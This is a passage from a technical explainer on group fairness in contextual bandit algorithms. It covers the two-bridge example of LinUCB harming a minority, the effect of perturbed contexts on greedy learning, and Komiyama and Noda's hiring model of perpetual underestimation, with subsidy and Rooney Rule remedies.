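1. After an initial period, drivers from C make up at least 90% of the minority drivers so far. The bottom bridge then has at least nine times as much data as the top one, so its margin is at most a third as wide.
2. With high probability, each bridge's average misses its true value by no more than half of that bridge's margin.
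3. The top bridge's score is therefore at least 1/2 plus half of its own margin. The bottom bridge's score is at most 1/2 − ε plus one and a half times its margin. Since that margin is at most a third of the top bridge's, the score is below 1/2 plus half of the top bridge's margin, and the top bridge wins.
4. The argument fails in a given round with a probability of order 1/√T, and a wrong choice costs 1/√T. Over T rounds the expected loss is of order T × 1/√T × 1/√T, which is a constant.

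The constant in the proof is loose. For a million drivers, the bound is about 21 units, far more than the 2.5 that the B drivers could lose in total, so at this size the evidence for the effect comes from the comparison of margins, not the theorem. As T grows, the bound falls towards 5, while the most the B drivers could lose, 0.0025√T, keeps rising.

### Why no algorithm gets the better result every time

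LinUCB does well in one run or the other, depending on which bridge is better. An ideal algorithm would match whichever run does better. Raghavan and colleagues proved that no such algorithm exists. If each bridge is equally likely to be the better one, every algorithm has an expected minority regret of order √T. The proof shows that the rewards never contain enough information to separate the two cases:

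1. Fix any algorithm. Let P be the probability distribution of everything it observes and does over T rounds when the top bridge is better, and let Q be the same when the bottom bridge is better. In both cases, count only runs with at least T/800 B drivers, which is half the expected number.
2. Measure how far apart the two distributions are by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(h) log(P(h)/Q(h)), summed over all possible histories h. It is zero when P and Q are identical and grows as they become easier to tell apart.
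3. Split the divergence into contributions from each round. Drivers arrive in the same way in both cases, and the algorithm can base its choices only on what it has seen, so arrivals and choices contribute nothing. Only the rewards contribute.
4. Each reward has a success probability of either 1/2 or 1/2 − ε, and therefore contributes at most 3.5ε². Over T rounds this adds up to at most 3.5ε²T. Since ε = 1/√T, the total is at most 3.5, however large T is.
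5. Let E be the event that the algorithm sends at least half of the B drivers over the bottom bridge. This is a mistake if the top bridge is better, and failing to do it is a mistake if the bottom bridge is better. A standard inequality states that P(E) + Q(not E) is at least ½e^(−KL(P‖Q)), which here is at least ½e^(−3.5), or about 0.015. The algorithm can't make both mistakes unlikely.
6. Either mistake sends at least half of the B drivers the wrong way, at a cost of ε each. With at least T/800 such drivers, the loss is at least T/800 × ½ × 1/√T = √T/1,600.

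Multiplying the loss by the probability of a mistake gives an expected regret of order √T. The runs left out in step 1 are too rare to change this.

The argument depends on the ε in step 4. If the gap were fixed, the divergence could grow with T and the algorithm would eventually learn which bridge is better. In the example, the gap shrinks as T grows, and the extra data only offset the difficulty of detecting a smaller gap.

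The explicit constant in this proof is also loose, because it guarantees a loss of only about 0.0024 units for a million drivers. By direct calculation, a learner that used everyone's data and always sent B drivers over the bridge with the higher average would lose about 1 unit, whichever bridge was better. Even at the end of the run, the higher average would belong to the better bridge only about two times in three. Choosing each B driver's bridge by coin toss would lose 1.25 units. LinUCB also loses about 1.25 units on average over the two cases, because its choice depends on the traffic and hardly at all on the rewards.

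In each case, one of LinUCB's two runs has constant minority regret. Every algorithm has regret of order √T in at least one case, so in that case it does worse than the better run by a factor of order √T.

### Why knowing the group does not help

"Every algorithm" includes algorithms that use group membership. A service could discard the majority's data whenever it serves the minority, or fit a separate model to each group. For the minority, either approach amounts to running LinUCB on the minority alone, which sends B drivers over the wrong bridge when the bottom one is better. Forbidding exploration on the minority does not help either, because the service must still send each B driver over some bridge.

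In the proof, group labels have the same distribution whichever bridge is better. They therefore carry no information about the bridges, and adding them to the history leaves the divergence unchanged. When groups have different needs, however, a label can reveal which arm suits a person.

An algorithm can easily avoid the externality by ignoring the majority's data when serving the minority. The minority's regret is then the same with or without the majority, so the externality is zero. But the algorithm also gives up the benefit of the majority's data when that data would have helped the minority, which Raghavan and colleagues describe as sometimes having to "leave money on the table".

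The example can be hard to reconcile with the idea that information is never harmful. That idea holds on average for a learner that can ignore data and makes the best possible use of it for the people in question. LinUCB isn't designed to do that. It scores an arm by how much data the arm has, regardless of who will be worse off while more is collected. Even so, the majority doesn't harm the minority on average across the two cases, because its presence moves the loss from one case to the other. The minority is worse off only when the majority's bridge is the better one.

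### How much the minority loses

With a million drivers, the B drivers in this example can lose at most about 2.5 units of reward in total, or two or three extra late arrivals. That is 0.001 for each of the 2,500 B drivers. The theorem concerns how the total loss grows with the number of drivers. The maximum is 25 units for 100 million drivers and 250 for 10 billion. As the number of drivers rises from a million to 10 billion, the gap between the bridges shrinks from 0.001 to 0.00001, so each affected driver loses less.

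LinUCB also harms B drivers when the gap between the bridges is much larger than 1/√T. The impossibility proof requires a gap that small to make the bridges nearly indistinguishable, but LinUCB sends B drivers over the bottom bridge because its wide margins outweigh the gap. With a million drivers, the two margins still differ by about 0.026 at the end of the run. If the top bridge were better by 0.02, LinUCB would still send nearly all B drivers over the bottom one, and they would lose about 50 units. A learner that followed the higher average would lose less than 1 unit, because a gap of 0.02 becomes visible in the data after some tens of thousands of drivers.

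No algorithm can reliably protect the B drivers when the gap is near 1/√T. If the gap is ten or twenty times larger, a better algorithm could protect them, and their loss results from how LinUCB explores.

### Does the harm last?

Baek and Farias, whose work uses bargaining theory to share out the burden of exploration, call the example "somewhat pathological". They object that the gap depends on the horizon T, the total number of rounds, whereas in practice a bridge does not become more like its neighbour because a service expects more drivers. They propose fixing the gap first and then letting T grow. Under that approach, the harm becomes negligible next to log T, the rate at which regret normally grows on a fixed problem, and in the long run the majority can only help the minority.

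This happens because drivers at A must cross the top bridge and drivers at C must cross the bottom one, so data on both bridges keep accumulating without anyone giving up a better option. Both margins shrink towards zero, and eventually the difference between them is smaller than any fixed gap. From then on, LinUCB sends drivers at B over the better bridge.

Without the majority, only B drivers can supply data on the top bridge. If the bottom bridge is better, each trial of the top one adds to their regret, and no algorithm that does well on every fixed problem can stop making such trials. For a gap of 0.001, the standard lower bound implies that every tenfold increase in T eventually adds at least about 1,150 units to their regret. When the majority is present, it tests the top bridge for them, so they avoid this regret.

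The objection is mathematically correct, but the long run it describes can take a very large number of drivers to reach. The following figures assume that the top bridge is better and that the margin factor is 2√(log t), where t is the number of drivers so far.

| Gap between the bridges | Drivers before LinUCB starts sending B drivers to the top bridge | Total loss to B drivers by then |
|---|---|---|
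| 0.1 | About 52,000 | 13 |
| 0.01 | About 7.5 million | 190 |
| 0.001 | About 1 billion | 2,500 |

In each row the loss then nearly stops, as Baek and Farias's argument implies. But a service with a million drivers and a gap of 0.01 would never reach that point, so its B drivers would take the worse bridge throughout, even though the gap does not depend on the horizon.

Other work on bandits shows why finite horizons matter. Garivier, Ménard and Stoltz (2016), in *Explore First, Exploit Next*, proved that regret on any bandit problem passes through three phases. It grows almost linearly at first, because the learner can't yet tell the arms apart, then goes through a transition as differences emerge, and only then grows logarithmically. They warn that this last phase "may often be out of reach in applications", especially when there are many arms. When they simulated Thompson sampling on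 six arms with success rates between 0.5% and 5%, regret was roughly linear at first and could stay well below the theoretical long-run "lower bound" unless T was extremely large. A formula that describes only the limit can therefore be a poor guide to what people experience before it.

The choice of ε = 1/√T also has parallels in other work. In *Diffusion Asymptotics for Sequential Experiments*, Wager and Xu (2021) studied experiments in which the gap between arms shrinks at this rate. They call this a "moderate data" regime, because the sample is too small to make the best arm obvious but the gap is large enough for a poor algorithm to cause substantial regret. The standard proof of the √T lower bound uses the same scaling. Wager and Xu also point to growing interest in small numbers of high-stakes experiments, such as trials of public health measures or of job-search help for refugees.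 An organisation running one of these has a limited number of participants, so it can't rely on how an algorithm performs as T goes to infinity.

Raghavan and colleagues built a toy example to prove that the harm is possible. Neither that example nor a scaling that makes problems as hard as possible shows how common the harm is. The margin factor of 7.4 is also cautious, and practical systems may use a smaller one. With a factor of 1 and a gap of 0.01, LinUCB would start to favour the top bridge after about 120,000 drivers instead of 7.5 million. The example also relies on contexts that never vary, and small random noise in every context lets a greedy learner avoid nearly all of the harm.

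Baek and Farias show that, in the long run, no group ends up worse off under an algorithm with the lowest possible total regret when each group has a fixed list of arms. But they acknowledge that in linear contextual bandits more generally, some groups may do worse than they would alone, even in the limit. Their simulations over 3,000 rounds agreed with the long-run theory but used gaps of 0.5 and 0.7. These gaps are roughly thirty times larger than 1/√3,000, so the simulations do not test the regime in which the two-bridge harm appears. Baek and Farias left a finite-time version of their framework to future work. One obstacle is that it needs an exact figure for how well each group could do alone over a given number of rounds, and such figures are hard to derive.

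Blanchard and Goyal (2025) later studied the finite-horizon question with a different measure in *Collaborative Min-Max Regret in Grouped Multi-Armed Bandits*. In their model, each group has its own list of arms, every group chooses an arm in every round, and all groups see all the rewards. They ask how low an algorithm can keep the worst-off group's regret on the hardest problem with T rounds. If the groups have no arms in common, sharing data doesn't help, and the lowest achievable regret is of order √(KT), where K is the number of arms on the longest list. If G groups all have the same K arms, it falls to order √(KT/G). With ten groups, five arms and a million rounds, regret drops from about 2,200 to about 700, ignoring constants.

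Their algorithm, Col-UCB, comes within a factor of log² T of the best achievable result for any pattern of shared arms. Pooling data can't worsen the best achievable guarantee in this model, because the groups could always choose to learn separately. This is consistent with the two-bridge example, in which the B drivers are worse off under an algorithm that doesn't account for which group does the exploring. Col-UCB accounts for this by giving less of the exploration to groups for which the uncertain arms look much worse than their best option.

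## How varied contexts can remove the harm (2018 to 2021)

In the two-bridge example, every driver at B faces the same choice. Real drivers differ. One might live nearer the top bridge, and another might leave home before the traffic builds up. In the second half of their 2018 paper, Raghavan and colleagues added small differences like these to the model. They proved that a greedy learner then serves the minority nearly as well as any other algorithm could, whether or not the majority is present. Kannan and colleagues had already shown that greedy regret is at most of order √T when contexts vary, but they did not compare greedy learning with other algorithms or look at groups.

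### Perturbed contexts and batches

Raghavan and colleagues call their model "perturbed context generation". Like Kannan and colleagues' model, it adds independent normal noise to every context, but it draws the mean contexts from a distribution that stays fixed over time instead of letting an adversary choose them. That distribution can take any form, including the three starting points of the two-bridge example. The perturbation size, written ρ instead of σ, is at most 1/√d. The reward noise is normal with standard deviation 1.

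The weights θ are also drawn at random from a prior, a probability distribution that describes how plausible each value is before any data arrive. Bayesian regret is regret averaged over this prior as well as over contexts and rewards, so an algorithm can have low Bayesian regret and still do badly for some values of θ.

The learner divides the rounds into batches of length Y and updates its estimate of θ only between batches. Many large services already work this way because their data reach the learning system after a delay. The Bayesian version of the greedy algorithm estimates θ by its average value given the prior and the data so far. The other version estimates θ by least squares and needs no prior. Both pick the arm with the highest predicted reward.

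### Imitating a reward

The proof uses rewards observed at some contexts in place of a reward at another. Suppose θ = (0.5, 0.3), and the learner has seen one reward at context (1, 0) and one at (0, 1). These rewards have expected values of 0.5 and 0.3, and each has variance 1. Their average has an expected value of 0.4, which is also the expected reward at the midpoint (0.5, 0.5).

Averaging two independent rewards reduces the variance from 1 to 1/2, and adding independent normal noise with variance 1/2 brings it back to 1. The result has the same distribution as a real reward at the midpoint, and producing it doesn't require knowing θ.

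Imitating a reward takes more data in a direction where the contexts hardly vary. Suppose the learner has rewards at (1, 0.1) and (1, −0.1) and wants to imitate one at (0, 1). Five times the difference between the two rewards has the right expected value, but its variance is 50, while a real reward has variance 1. Adding noise can only raise the variance, so a single pair is not enough. Averaging over 50 such pairs brings the variance down to 1. The imitation therefore takes 100 rewards, or 1/0.1², when the second number varies by 0.1. It would take 400 if the contexts varied half as much. This is why a factor of 1/ρ² appears in the theorems.

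The general recipe uses the whole batch. Let Z be the sum of xᵢxᵢᵀ over the contexts chosen in the batch. The imitated reward at context x is

Σ wᵢrᵢ + ξ, where wᵢ = xᵢᵀ Z⁻¹ x

The weighted sum has expected value θ · x and variance xᵀ Z⁻¹ x. If that variance is at most 1, adding normal noise ξ can bring it up to 1, the variance of a real reward. A batch can therefore imitate a reward at x if it estimates θ · x at least as precisely as one real trial of x would. LinUCB multiplies the square root of xᵀ Z⁻¹ x by α to get its uncertainty margin.

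This works for every context of length up to R if the smallest eigenvalue of Z is at least R². Raghavan and colleagues show that the eigenvalue reaches this value by using Kannan and colleagues' result that selected contexts still vary in every direction. A batch length of order 1/ρ², up to logarithmic factors, is enough with very high probability.

### From one reward to a whole algorithm

Now take any other bandit algorithm as a rival. The greedy learner's data are enough to reproduce a slower run of that rival:

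1. Show the rival a set of contexts and let it choose one.
2. Use the first batch of the greedy learner's data to imitate the reward for that choice, and pass this reward to the rival.
3. Show the rival the next set of contexts and repeat with the second batch, and so on.

After t rounds, the greedy learner has enough data to simulate about t/Y rounds of the rival algorithm, and the simulated history has the same distribution as a real one. The proof requires only that this simulation be possible, so no one has to run it.

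The Bayesian greedy learner picks the arm with the highest expected reward given its data. The slowed-down rival bases its choice on the same data plus random noise independent of θ, so its choice can't be better on average over the prior. The greedy learner therefore does at least as well in each round of a batch as the rival does in the one round it completes per batch.

A rival may give up reward to learn about a neglected arm, but the greedy learner's ordinary data already contain equivalent information. This argument depends on averaging over the prior. No learner can beat a rival that always acts as if θ were (0.5, 0.3) when that is true, and none can match such a rival for every possible θ. The argument also depends on a stable population, because it compares the rival's early rounds with the greedy learner's much later ones.

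Raghavan and colleagues showed that the least-squares version's estimate differs from the Bayesian one by order 1/t after t rounds. Summed over T rounds, this difference adds regret of order log T.

### Total regret

Let R₀(n) be the Bayesian regret of any rival after n rounds. Theorem 6 states that, with long enough batches and leaving out logarithms, the greedy algorithm's Bayesian regret is at most

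- Y · R₀(T/Y) plus a term of order 1/T for the Bayesian version
- Y · R₀(T/Y) plus a term of order √d/ρ² for the least-squares version.

Suppose a rival's regret over n rounds is √n, the batch length is 100 and there are a million rounds. The main term is 100 × √10,000 = 10,000, while the rival's regret over a million rounds is 1,000, so the theorem allows greedy learning to have ten times the rival's regret. This ratio grows very slowly with T because the required batch length grows only as a power of log T.

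Theorem 6 doesn't say how low regret can be. Theorem 7 gives a bound for LinUCB and both greedy algorithms. Leaving out logarithms again, their Bayesian regret is at most of order

d² K^(2/3) T^(1/3) / ρ²

The T^(1/3) comes from separating small mistakes from large ones:

1. Choose a threshold γ. Noise in the contexts makes near-ties rare, so the two best arms differ by less than γ in at most a share of rounds proportional to γ/ρ.
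2. A mistake that costs less than γ can happen only in those rounds. Over T rounds such mistakes cost at most an amount of order Tγ²/ρ.
3. A larger loss r satisfies r ≤ r²/γ. Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues had shown in 2011 that the sum of LinUCB's squared losses grows only as a power of log T. The larger mistakes therefore cost at most an amount of order 1/γ.
4. Setting γ = T^(−1/3) makes both amounts of order T^(1/3).

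With a million rounds, γ is 0.01 and each amount is about 100, ignoring the other factors. Theorem 6 then gives the same rate for the greedy algorithms, with LinUCB as the comparison algorithm.

For a million people, T^(1/3) is 100, a clear improvement on √T, which is 1,000. But with two features, two arms and ρ = 0.1, the other factors in the bound multiply T^(1/3) by about 635. The bound is then about 63,500 units, or about 0.06 per person.

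Theorem 7 also requires either a prior mean of length at least 1 + √(3 log T) or at least log T / log log T features. For a million rounds, that means a length of about 7.4 or six features. These conditions keep θ away from zero. If θ had length 1/√T, the arms' expected rewards would differ by at most about 1/√T, which is too little to tell the arms apart from the observed rewards. Regret of order √T would then be unavoidable, however varied the contexts.

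Later work found faster rates. Ghosh and Sankararaman (2022), in *Breaking the √T Barrier*, showed that the regret of LR-SCB, a non-greedy algorithm, grows only as a power of log T when contexts are random. Kim and Oh (2024), in *Local Anti-Concentration Class*, proved the same kind of bound for the greedy algorithm, under a condition that normal, uniform, exponential and several heavy-tailed distributions satisfy. *Demystifying Online Clustering of Bandits* (2025) also lists results in which LinUCB's regret on a fixed problem stops growing. T^(1/3) is therefore not the best rate in general, although no such result can hold uniformly for weights as small as 1/√T.

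### The guarantee for the minority

Theorem 9 applies the same argument to groups. Take any algorithm and run it once on everyone and once on the minority alone. Let R_min(T) be the lower of its two minority Bayesian regrets. Leaving out logarithms, both greedy algorithms, when run on everyone, have minority Bayesian regret of at most

Y · R_min(T) + a term of order √d/ρ²

Only the rounds in which a minority member arrives count in the proof. A competing algorithm that runs on the minority alone is equivalent to one that ignores the other rounds, so the imitation argument also applies to it.

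With noise in the contexts, data from the majority can help to imitate a reward for a minority member. In the original two-bridge example, every majority driver has context (1, 0), and no combination of such contexts gives (0, 1), so even a million crossings of the top bridge give no information about the bottom one. Noise makes the majority's contexts vary a little in the second number as well, so their rewards carry some information about both weights.

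Raghavan and colleagues conclude that negative group externalities "essentially vanish" under these conditions, but this refers to growth rates, not the size of the loss. If a minority would lose 10 units on its own and the batch length is 100, the theorem still allows a loss of up to 1,000 units plus the extra term in the full population.

### The two bridges with noise

Applying noise of size 0.1 to the two-bridge example shows what changes. As before, the weights are 0.5 for the top bridge and 0.499 for the bottom one. A driver at B now has contexts (1, 0) and (0, 1), each with its own noise. The difference in expected reward between the two routes is

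0.001 + θ · (noise in the top context − noise in the bottom context)

The second part has a standard deviation of √2 × 0.1 × 0.71, or about 0.1. The top bridge is better for 50.4% of B drivers and the bottom bridge for the rest. The difference between the two routes is far larger than 0.001 for most of these drivers and within 0.001 for only about 0.8%.

The service now needs estimates of both weights that are accurate enough to interpret each driver's context, and an error of 0.01 does little harm. It no longer needs to identify the bridge that is better on average. If it always sent B drivers over that bridge, they would lose about 100 units in total, because nearly half of them would be better off on the other one.

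The following losses come from direct calculation for a million drivers, 50,000 of them in the minority. The calculation assumes reward noise with a standard deviation of 1, a greedy learner that updates after every driver, and the same LinUCB margin factor as before, 7.4. Drivers at A and C still have only one route.

| | Loss to B drivers, run on everyone | Loss to B drivers, run on the minority alone |
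|---|---|---|
| Greedy (least squares) | About 0.6 | About 10 |
| LinUCB | About 10 | About 70 |

These figures are almost the same whichever bridge is better on average. The majority now helps the minority under both algorithms by providing data on the top bridge.

LinUCB still steers some B drivers towards the bottom bridge to learn about it. At the end of the run on everyone, its margins differ by about 0.02, which changes the choice only for drivers whose two routes are nearly equal. Without noise, a difference of that size determined the route for almost every B driver.

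### How much of the original problem this solves

Raghavan and colleagues write that Theorem 9 "sidesteps" their impossibility result. It does so partly by using an easier benchmark. The impossibility result compares an algorithm with the better of LinUCB's two runs in each case, whereas Theorem 9 averages each run over the prior and then takes the lower average.

In the example without noise, those benchmarks are very different. Both of LinUCB's runs lose about 1.25 units on average, so a coin toss matches the lower average. No algorithm can match the better run in each case, which loses almost nothing.

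The improvement therefore comes mainly from the noise, which lets good algorithms achieve a much lower regret. The noise also changes the problem, because the impossibility proof depends on every B driver facing the same tiny gap. Noise of size 0.1 replaces that gap with individual differences about a hundred times as large, which the service can observe. If real B drivers all live on the same street and leave at the same time, the original example describes them better. If the noise size ρ were only 0.001, the individual differences would be no larger than the gap, and the factor 1/ρ² would be a million.

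The 2018 theorems also assume a different prior from the impossibility result, a normal one instead of two equally likely values of θ. A normal prior with a standard deviation of about 1/√T can come close to the hard case, because the bridges then probably differ by about that much. But the extra term for least squares is proportional to one over the prior's smallest standard deviation. With such a narrow prior, this term is of order √T, as large as the harm that the theorem is supposed to exclude. The Bayesian version doesn't have this problem.

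The same team extended the greedy results in *Greedy Algorithm almost Dominates in Smoothed Contextual Bandits* (2020). The revision of December 2021 allows any prior for the Bayesian version, including one with two values, while the least-squares version still has a constant that depends on the prior. The revision does not restate the minority theorem. This makes little difference in the two-bridge example, since all the regret falls on B drivers and a bound on total regret also bounds theirs. Raghavan, Slivkins and colleagues (2023) published the final version in the *SIAM Journal on Computing*.

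### How long the batches have to be

The 2018 paper gives an explicit formula for a sufficient batch length. With a million rounds, two features, two arms and ρ = 0.1, that length is about 4.5 million rounds, so the first batch would be longer than the whole run. With 100 million rounds, it is about 9 million, which leaves only about eleven batches, so the theorems give no useful guarantee at either size.

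The formula gives such a large value because the proof must cover every distribution of mean contexts. The proof relies on the smallest eigenvalue increasing by only ρ²/(2 log T), about 0.0004 here, in only one round out of four. It then adds a large safety factor so that every batch in the run almost certainly succeeds.

In the two-bridge example with noise, the smallest eigenvalue grows by about 0.06 per driver because drivers from C supply data on the bottom bridge. It has to reach about 5.4, which takes about a hundred drivers on average. The data can therefore become varied enough far sooner than the formula requires, but an organisation would have to check whether this happens in its own data.

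The dependence on 1/ρ² is harder to avoid. If a population varies a lot in age but hardly at all in income, the algorithm learns the weight on income slowly. Increasing T eventually makes up for this, but the algorithm still uses a poor estimate to make choices for people who arrive early.

### When the noise is the same for every arm

The T^(1/3) bound also depends on the noise differing between arms. The 2021 revision considers a second model, in which each round has a single random shift that applies to every arm's context. Write e for this shift and μ₁ and μ₂ for the mean contexts of two arms. The difference in their expected rewards is then

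θ · (μ₁ + e) − θ · (μ₂ + e) = θ · (μ₁ − μ₂)

The noise cancels, so it no longer makes near-ties rare. It still makes the data more varied, so greedy learning nearly matches every other algorithm, as before. *Greedy Algorithm almost Dominates in Smoothed Contextual Bandits* includes a proof that every algorithm in this setting has regret of order √T on some problems.

With shared noise, every B driver in the two-bridge example again faces a gap of exactly 0.001. After a million drivers, a least-squares estimate of the difference between the two weights is typically off by about 0.004, four times the gap. LinUCB's margins outweigh the gap, as they did without noise, so the majority's traffic decides the route. A greedy learner avoids that effect, but it can't reliably find the better bridge.

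The right model depends on what the features describe. Independent noise suits features of the match between a person and an arm, such as a driver's distance from each bridge. Shared noise suits features of the person alone, such as age, which stay the same whichever arm the learner picks. With a single shared θ, such features raise or lower every arm's predicted reward equally and never affect the choice. A population can therefore vary widely in a service's records and still contain a group whose members all face the same choice between nearly equal arms.

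## Hiring models in which a small group stays misjudged (2020 onwards)

In the two-bridge example with noise, majority drivers' trips improved the predictions for minority drivers because one set of weights applied to everyone. In hiring, however, an employer may have to read the same exam score or recommendation letter differently for applicants from different backgrounds, so its experience with one group may be little help in judging the other. In *On Statistical Discrimination as a Failure of Social Learning*, Komiyama and Noda (2020; final version in *Management Science*, 2024) showed that a small group can then stay shut out of jobs, even if no employer is prejudiced and applicants vary widely. A lack of exploration causes this harm, unlike in the original two-bridge example, where exploration caused it.

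### A market of short-sighted firms

In the model, N firms hire one worker each, one after another. A fixed number of candidates from each of two groups applies to every firm. The firm sees each candidate's group and characteristics x, such as test scores, but discovers a worker's skill only after hiring. For a candidate from group g,

skill = θ_g · x + noise

Every firm adds its hire's characteristics and skill to a public database. The next firm uses ridge regression on this data to estimate θ_g separately for each group, then hires the candidate with the highest predicted skill. Because each firm hires only once, it has no reason to hire someone with lower predicted skill to give later firms more information. The market therefore behaves like the greedy algorithm, with the candidates as arms.

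In the main theorems, the two groups have the same distribution of characteristics and the same true weights. The firms don't know this, so they keep separate estimates. Any lasting gap in hiring must then come from the learning process.

Regret has a narrower meaning here than in the driving example. It counts the skill that firms miss by not hiring the best candidate, and leaves out what rejected candidates lose.

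### How one bad start preserves itself

The following example mostly uses the settings of Komiyama and Noda's simulations. Each candidate has one test score, with a mean of 3 and a standard deviation of 2, and the noise in skill also has a standard deviation of 2. Ten majority and two minority candidates apply for each job. Suppose the true weight is 1 for both groups and firms already know the majority's weight.

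1. The database starts with two minority workers, who scored 2 and 4. Their expected skills are 2 and 4, but by bad luck their actual skills are 0 and 1.
2. Ridge regression gives an estimated weight of (2 × 0 + 4 × 1) / (2² + 4² + 1), or about 0.19. With those two scores, an estimate this low happens about 4% of the time.
3. The best of the ten majority candidates scores about 6 on average, so the firm predicts a skill of 6. A minority candidate would need a score of about 32 to match that.
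4. The firm hires from the majority, and the database gains one more majority record. The next firm has the same two minority records and arrives at the same estimate of 0.19.

Komiyama and Noda call this "perpetual underestimation," meaning that no firm hires from the group again after the initial sample. In the example, the best of the twelve candidates belongs to the minority one time in six, so about 167 of 1,000 firms pass over the best person. The average expected skill of the people hired falls only from about 6.3 to 6.1, because the runner-up is usually nearly as good. Firms might not notice this 3% loss, even though it comes from hiring no minority candidates.

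Researchers studying predictive policing had already warned about this kind of feedback. Suppose two districts have the same crime rate, but one starts with 60 recorded crimes and the other with 40. If every patrol goes to the district with more records, officers find more crime there and its count keeps rising, while the other count stays at 40. In *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017) used a mathematical model to prove why such loops occur, and showed how to adjust a system's inputs so that it learns the true crime rates. Without such an adjustment, incidents that residents report weaken the loop but don't remove it.

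### Why the population ratio matters

An underestimated minority candidate still gets hired if all the majority candidates for a job happen to be weak. This happens less often when more majority candidates apply. The table gives the expected number of minority hires per 1,000 jobs, calculated directly, assuming that two minority candidates apply for each job and the estimate stays fixed.

| Estimated weight for the minority (true weight 1) | Two majority candidates per job | Ten majority candidates per job |
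|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 500 | 167 |
| 0.6 | About 200 | About 7 |
| 0.4 | About 80 | About 0.1 |
| 0.2 | About 20 | Less than 0.001 |

With equal numbers of minority and majority candidates, even an estimate of 0.2 leads to about 20 minority hires per 1,000 jobs, and each hire adds data that tends to correct the estimate. With ten majority candidates per job, the same estimate would probably last for millions of jobs.

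When one candidate from each group applies for every job, Komiyama and Noda proved that expected regret is at most of order √N, ignoring logarithmic factors, with no minimum size for the initial sample. The constant in the bound is inversely proportional to the probability that a candidate's score is below 0. When the majority candidate's score is negative, so is their predicted skill, and a minority candidate with a positive score can win the job despite a very low estimated weight. If scores have a mean of 3 and a standard deviation of 2, the probability of a negative score is 6.7%. Halving the standard deviation cuts it to 0.13%, which makes the bound about fifty times larger.

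The second theorem shows that with one minority candidate and more than log₂ N majority candidates per job, regret grows in proportion to N, apart from logarithmic factors. The log₂ N threshold comes from the chance that every majority candidate for a job scores below average. With ten majority candidates, that chance is (1/2)¹⁰, or 1 in 1,024, so over 1,000 jobs there is about a 38% chance that it never happens. Every firm then has at least one majority candidate who scores average or better, and if the minority's estimate starts out low enough, no firm ever hires from the minority. The theorem therefore requires about ten majority candidates per job for 1,000 jobs and twenty for a million, and real openings often draw far more applicants.

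The simulation results match both theorems. Komiyama and Noda simulated the market 4,000 times, with 1,000 jobs in each run and two minority candidates per job. Perpetual underestimation was rare with two majority candidates per job and became more frequent as they raised that number to 10, 30 and 100.

Variety among candidates therefore helps only partly. It makes scores vary within each group, but when firms keep separate estimates, hires from one group don't improve the estimate for the other. A million majority hires would leave the minority's estimate at 0.19. Pooling the data would solve the problem in this example because the true weights are the same for both groups. If they differed, a pooled estimate would mostly reflect the majority's weights.

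### Paying firms to explore

Information about the minority is a public good, and Komiyama and Noda's first remedy is a government subsidy for producing it. The subsidy is based on upper confidence bounds, the principle behind LinUCB. For each candidate, it equals the gap between the predicted skill and the highest skill plausibly consistent with the data. If a firm predicts a skill of 1 but a skill of 7 is still plausible, the government offers 6 for hiring that person. This makes it profitable for the firm to hire whomever the upper-confidence-bound algorithm would choose. Regret and total subsidies are both at most of order √N, ignoring logarithmic factors.

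This scheme never quite ends, because some uncertainty always remains. The hybrid mechanism stops the subsidy for a candidate once the uncertainty margin falls to

a × σₓ × (length of the estimated weight vector)

Here σₓ is the standard deviation of the characteristics and a is a constant that the government chooses. Apart from a, the expression measures how much predicted skill varies within the candidate's group. Once the uncertainty is small compared with that variation, strong minority candidates stand out often enough for firms to keep hiring them without a subsidy. With a = 1 and σₓ = 2, the subsidy stops when the margin falls to 2 if the estimated weight is 1, but the margin must fall to 0.4 if the estimate is 0.2. A group with a low estimate therefore keeps its subsidy until firms know more about it.

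Regret remains of order √N, but the total subsidy now grows only as a power of log N. The bound on regret contains the factor e^(a²/4), and the bound on the subsidy contains e^(3a²/4)/a². Reducing a from 1 to 0.1 lowers the regret factor from about 1.3 to almost exactly 1, but raises the subsidy factor from about 2.1 to about 100.

In the simulations, the hybrid mechanism had lower regret than the permanent subsidy, probably because it didn't over-explore the minority. It also cost much less and never led to perpetual underestimation. Komiyama and Noda compared the hybrid with Kannan and colleagues' warm start. Greedy hiring needed at least 50 initial hires, split in proportion to the groups, to reduce perpetual underestimation. With 20 or more initial hires, the warm start cost more than a version of the hybrid that pays only enough to change a firm's decision. That version is hard to use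 in practice, because the government would need to know about the candidates each firm turned down.

### The Rooney Rule

The other remedy, the Rooney Rule, costs the government nothing. It comes from American football, where the National Football League required teams to interview, but not to hire, ethnic-minority candidates for head coaching and senior operations jobs.

To study it, Komiyama and Noda added a second stage to the model. Each firm picks two finalists based on their characteristics, and an interview then reveals part of the skill that the characteristics couldn't predict. The rule requires one finalist from each group. Without it, firms may pick two majority finalists every time, so interviews alone don't prevent perpetual underestimation.

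Suppose the minority finalist scored 4 and the majority finalist scored 6. With estimated weights of 0.2 and 1, their predicted skills are 0.8 and 6, so the minority finalist has to outscore the other by more than 5.2 in the interview. If the part of skill that interviews reveal has a standard deviation of 2, this happens about 3% of the time, which is often enough to build up data. With a standard deviation of 1, it happens about 0.01% of the time. The rule therefore depends on interviews revealing enough about skill to reverse the predicted ranking.

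A permanent Rooney Rule also produces regret in proportion to N, because it keeps some of the best candidates out of interviews even when firms know the true weights. When ten majority and two minority candidates from identical groups apply, the best two both belong to the majority 68% of the time, and the rule then excludes one of them. In the simulations, the permanent rule led to higher regret than unregulated hiring. Applying the rule for the first 100 jobs and then dropping it led to lower regret and fairer hiring.

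Temporary measures are enough in this model because the weights never change, so old data stay valid. Once both estimates are accurate, greedy firms hire from both groups and keep collecting data. If the meaning of a qualification changed over time, firms relying on old records could make mistakes again after the policy had ended. The model also assumes that employers share all their data, measure skill without bias and have no prejudice, and that workers' skills are fixed. Komiyama and Noda point out that candidates who expect rejection may invest less in their skills, which would worsen both the inequality and the loss to firms. Fairness and low regret could also conflict if the groups really differed, but the model assumes they are identical.

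### A test on résumé screening

*Recent Contributions to Theories of Discrimination* (2022), a survey of economic theory, pairs Komiyama and Noda's model with a study of a large American company. That study, *Hiring as Exploration* by Li, Raymond and Bergman (2025), examined 88,666 job applications from January 2016 to April 2019 in fields such as consulting, financial analysis and data science. It began as a 2020 working paper and appeared in the *Review of Economic Studies* in 2026.

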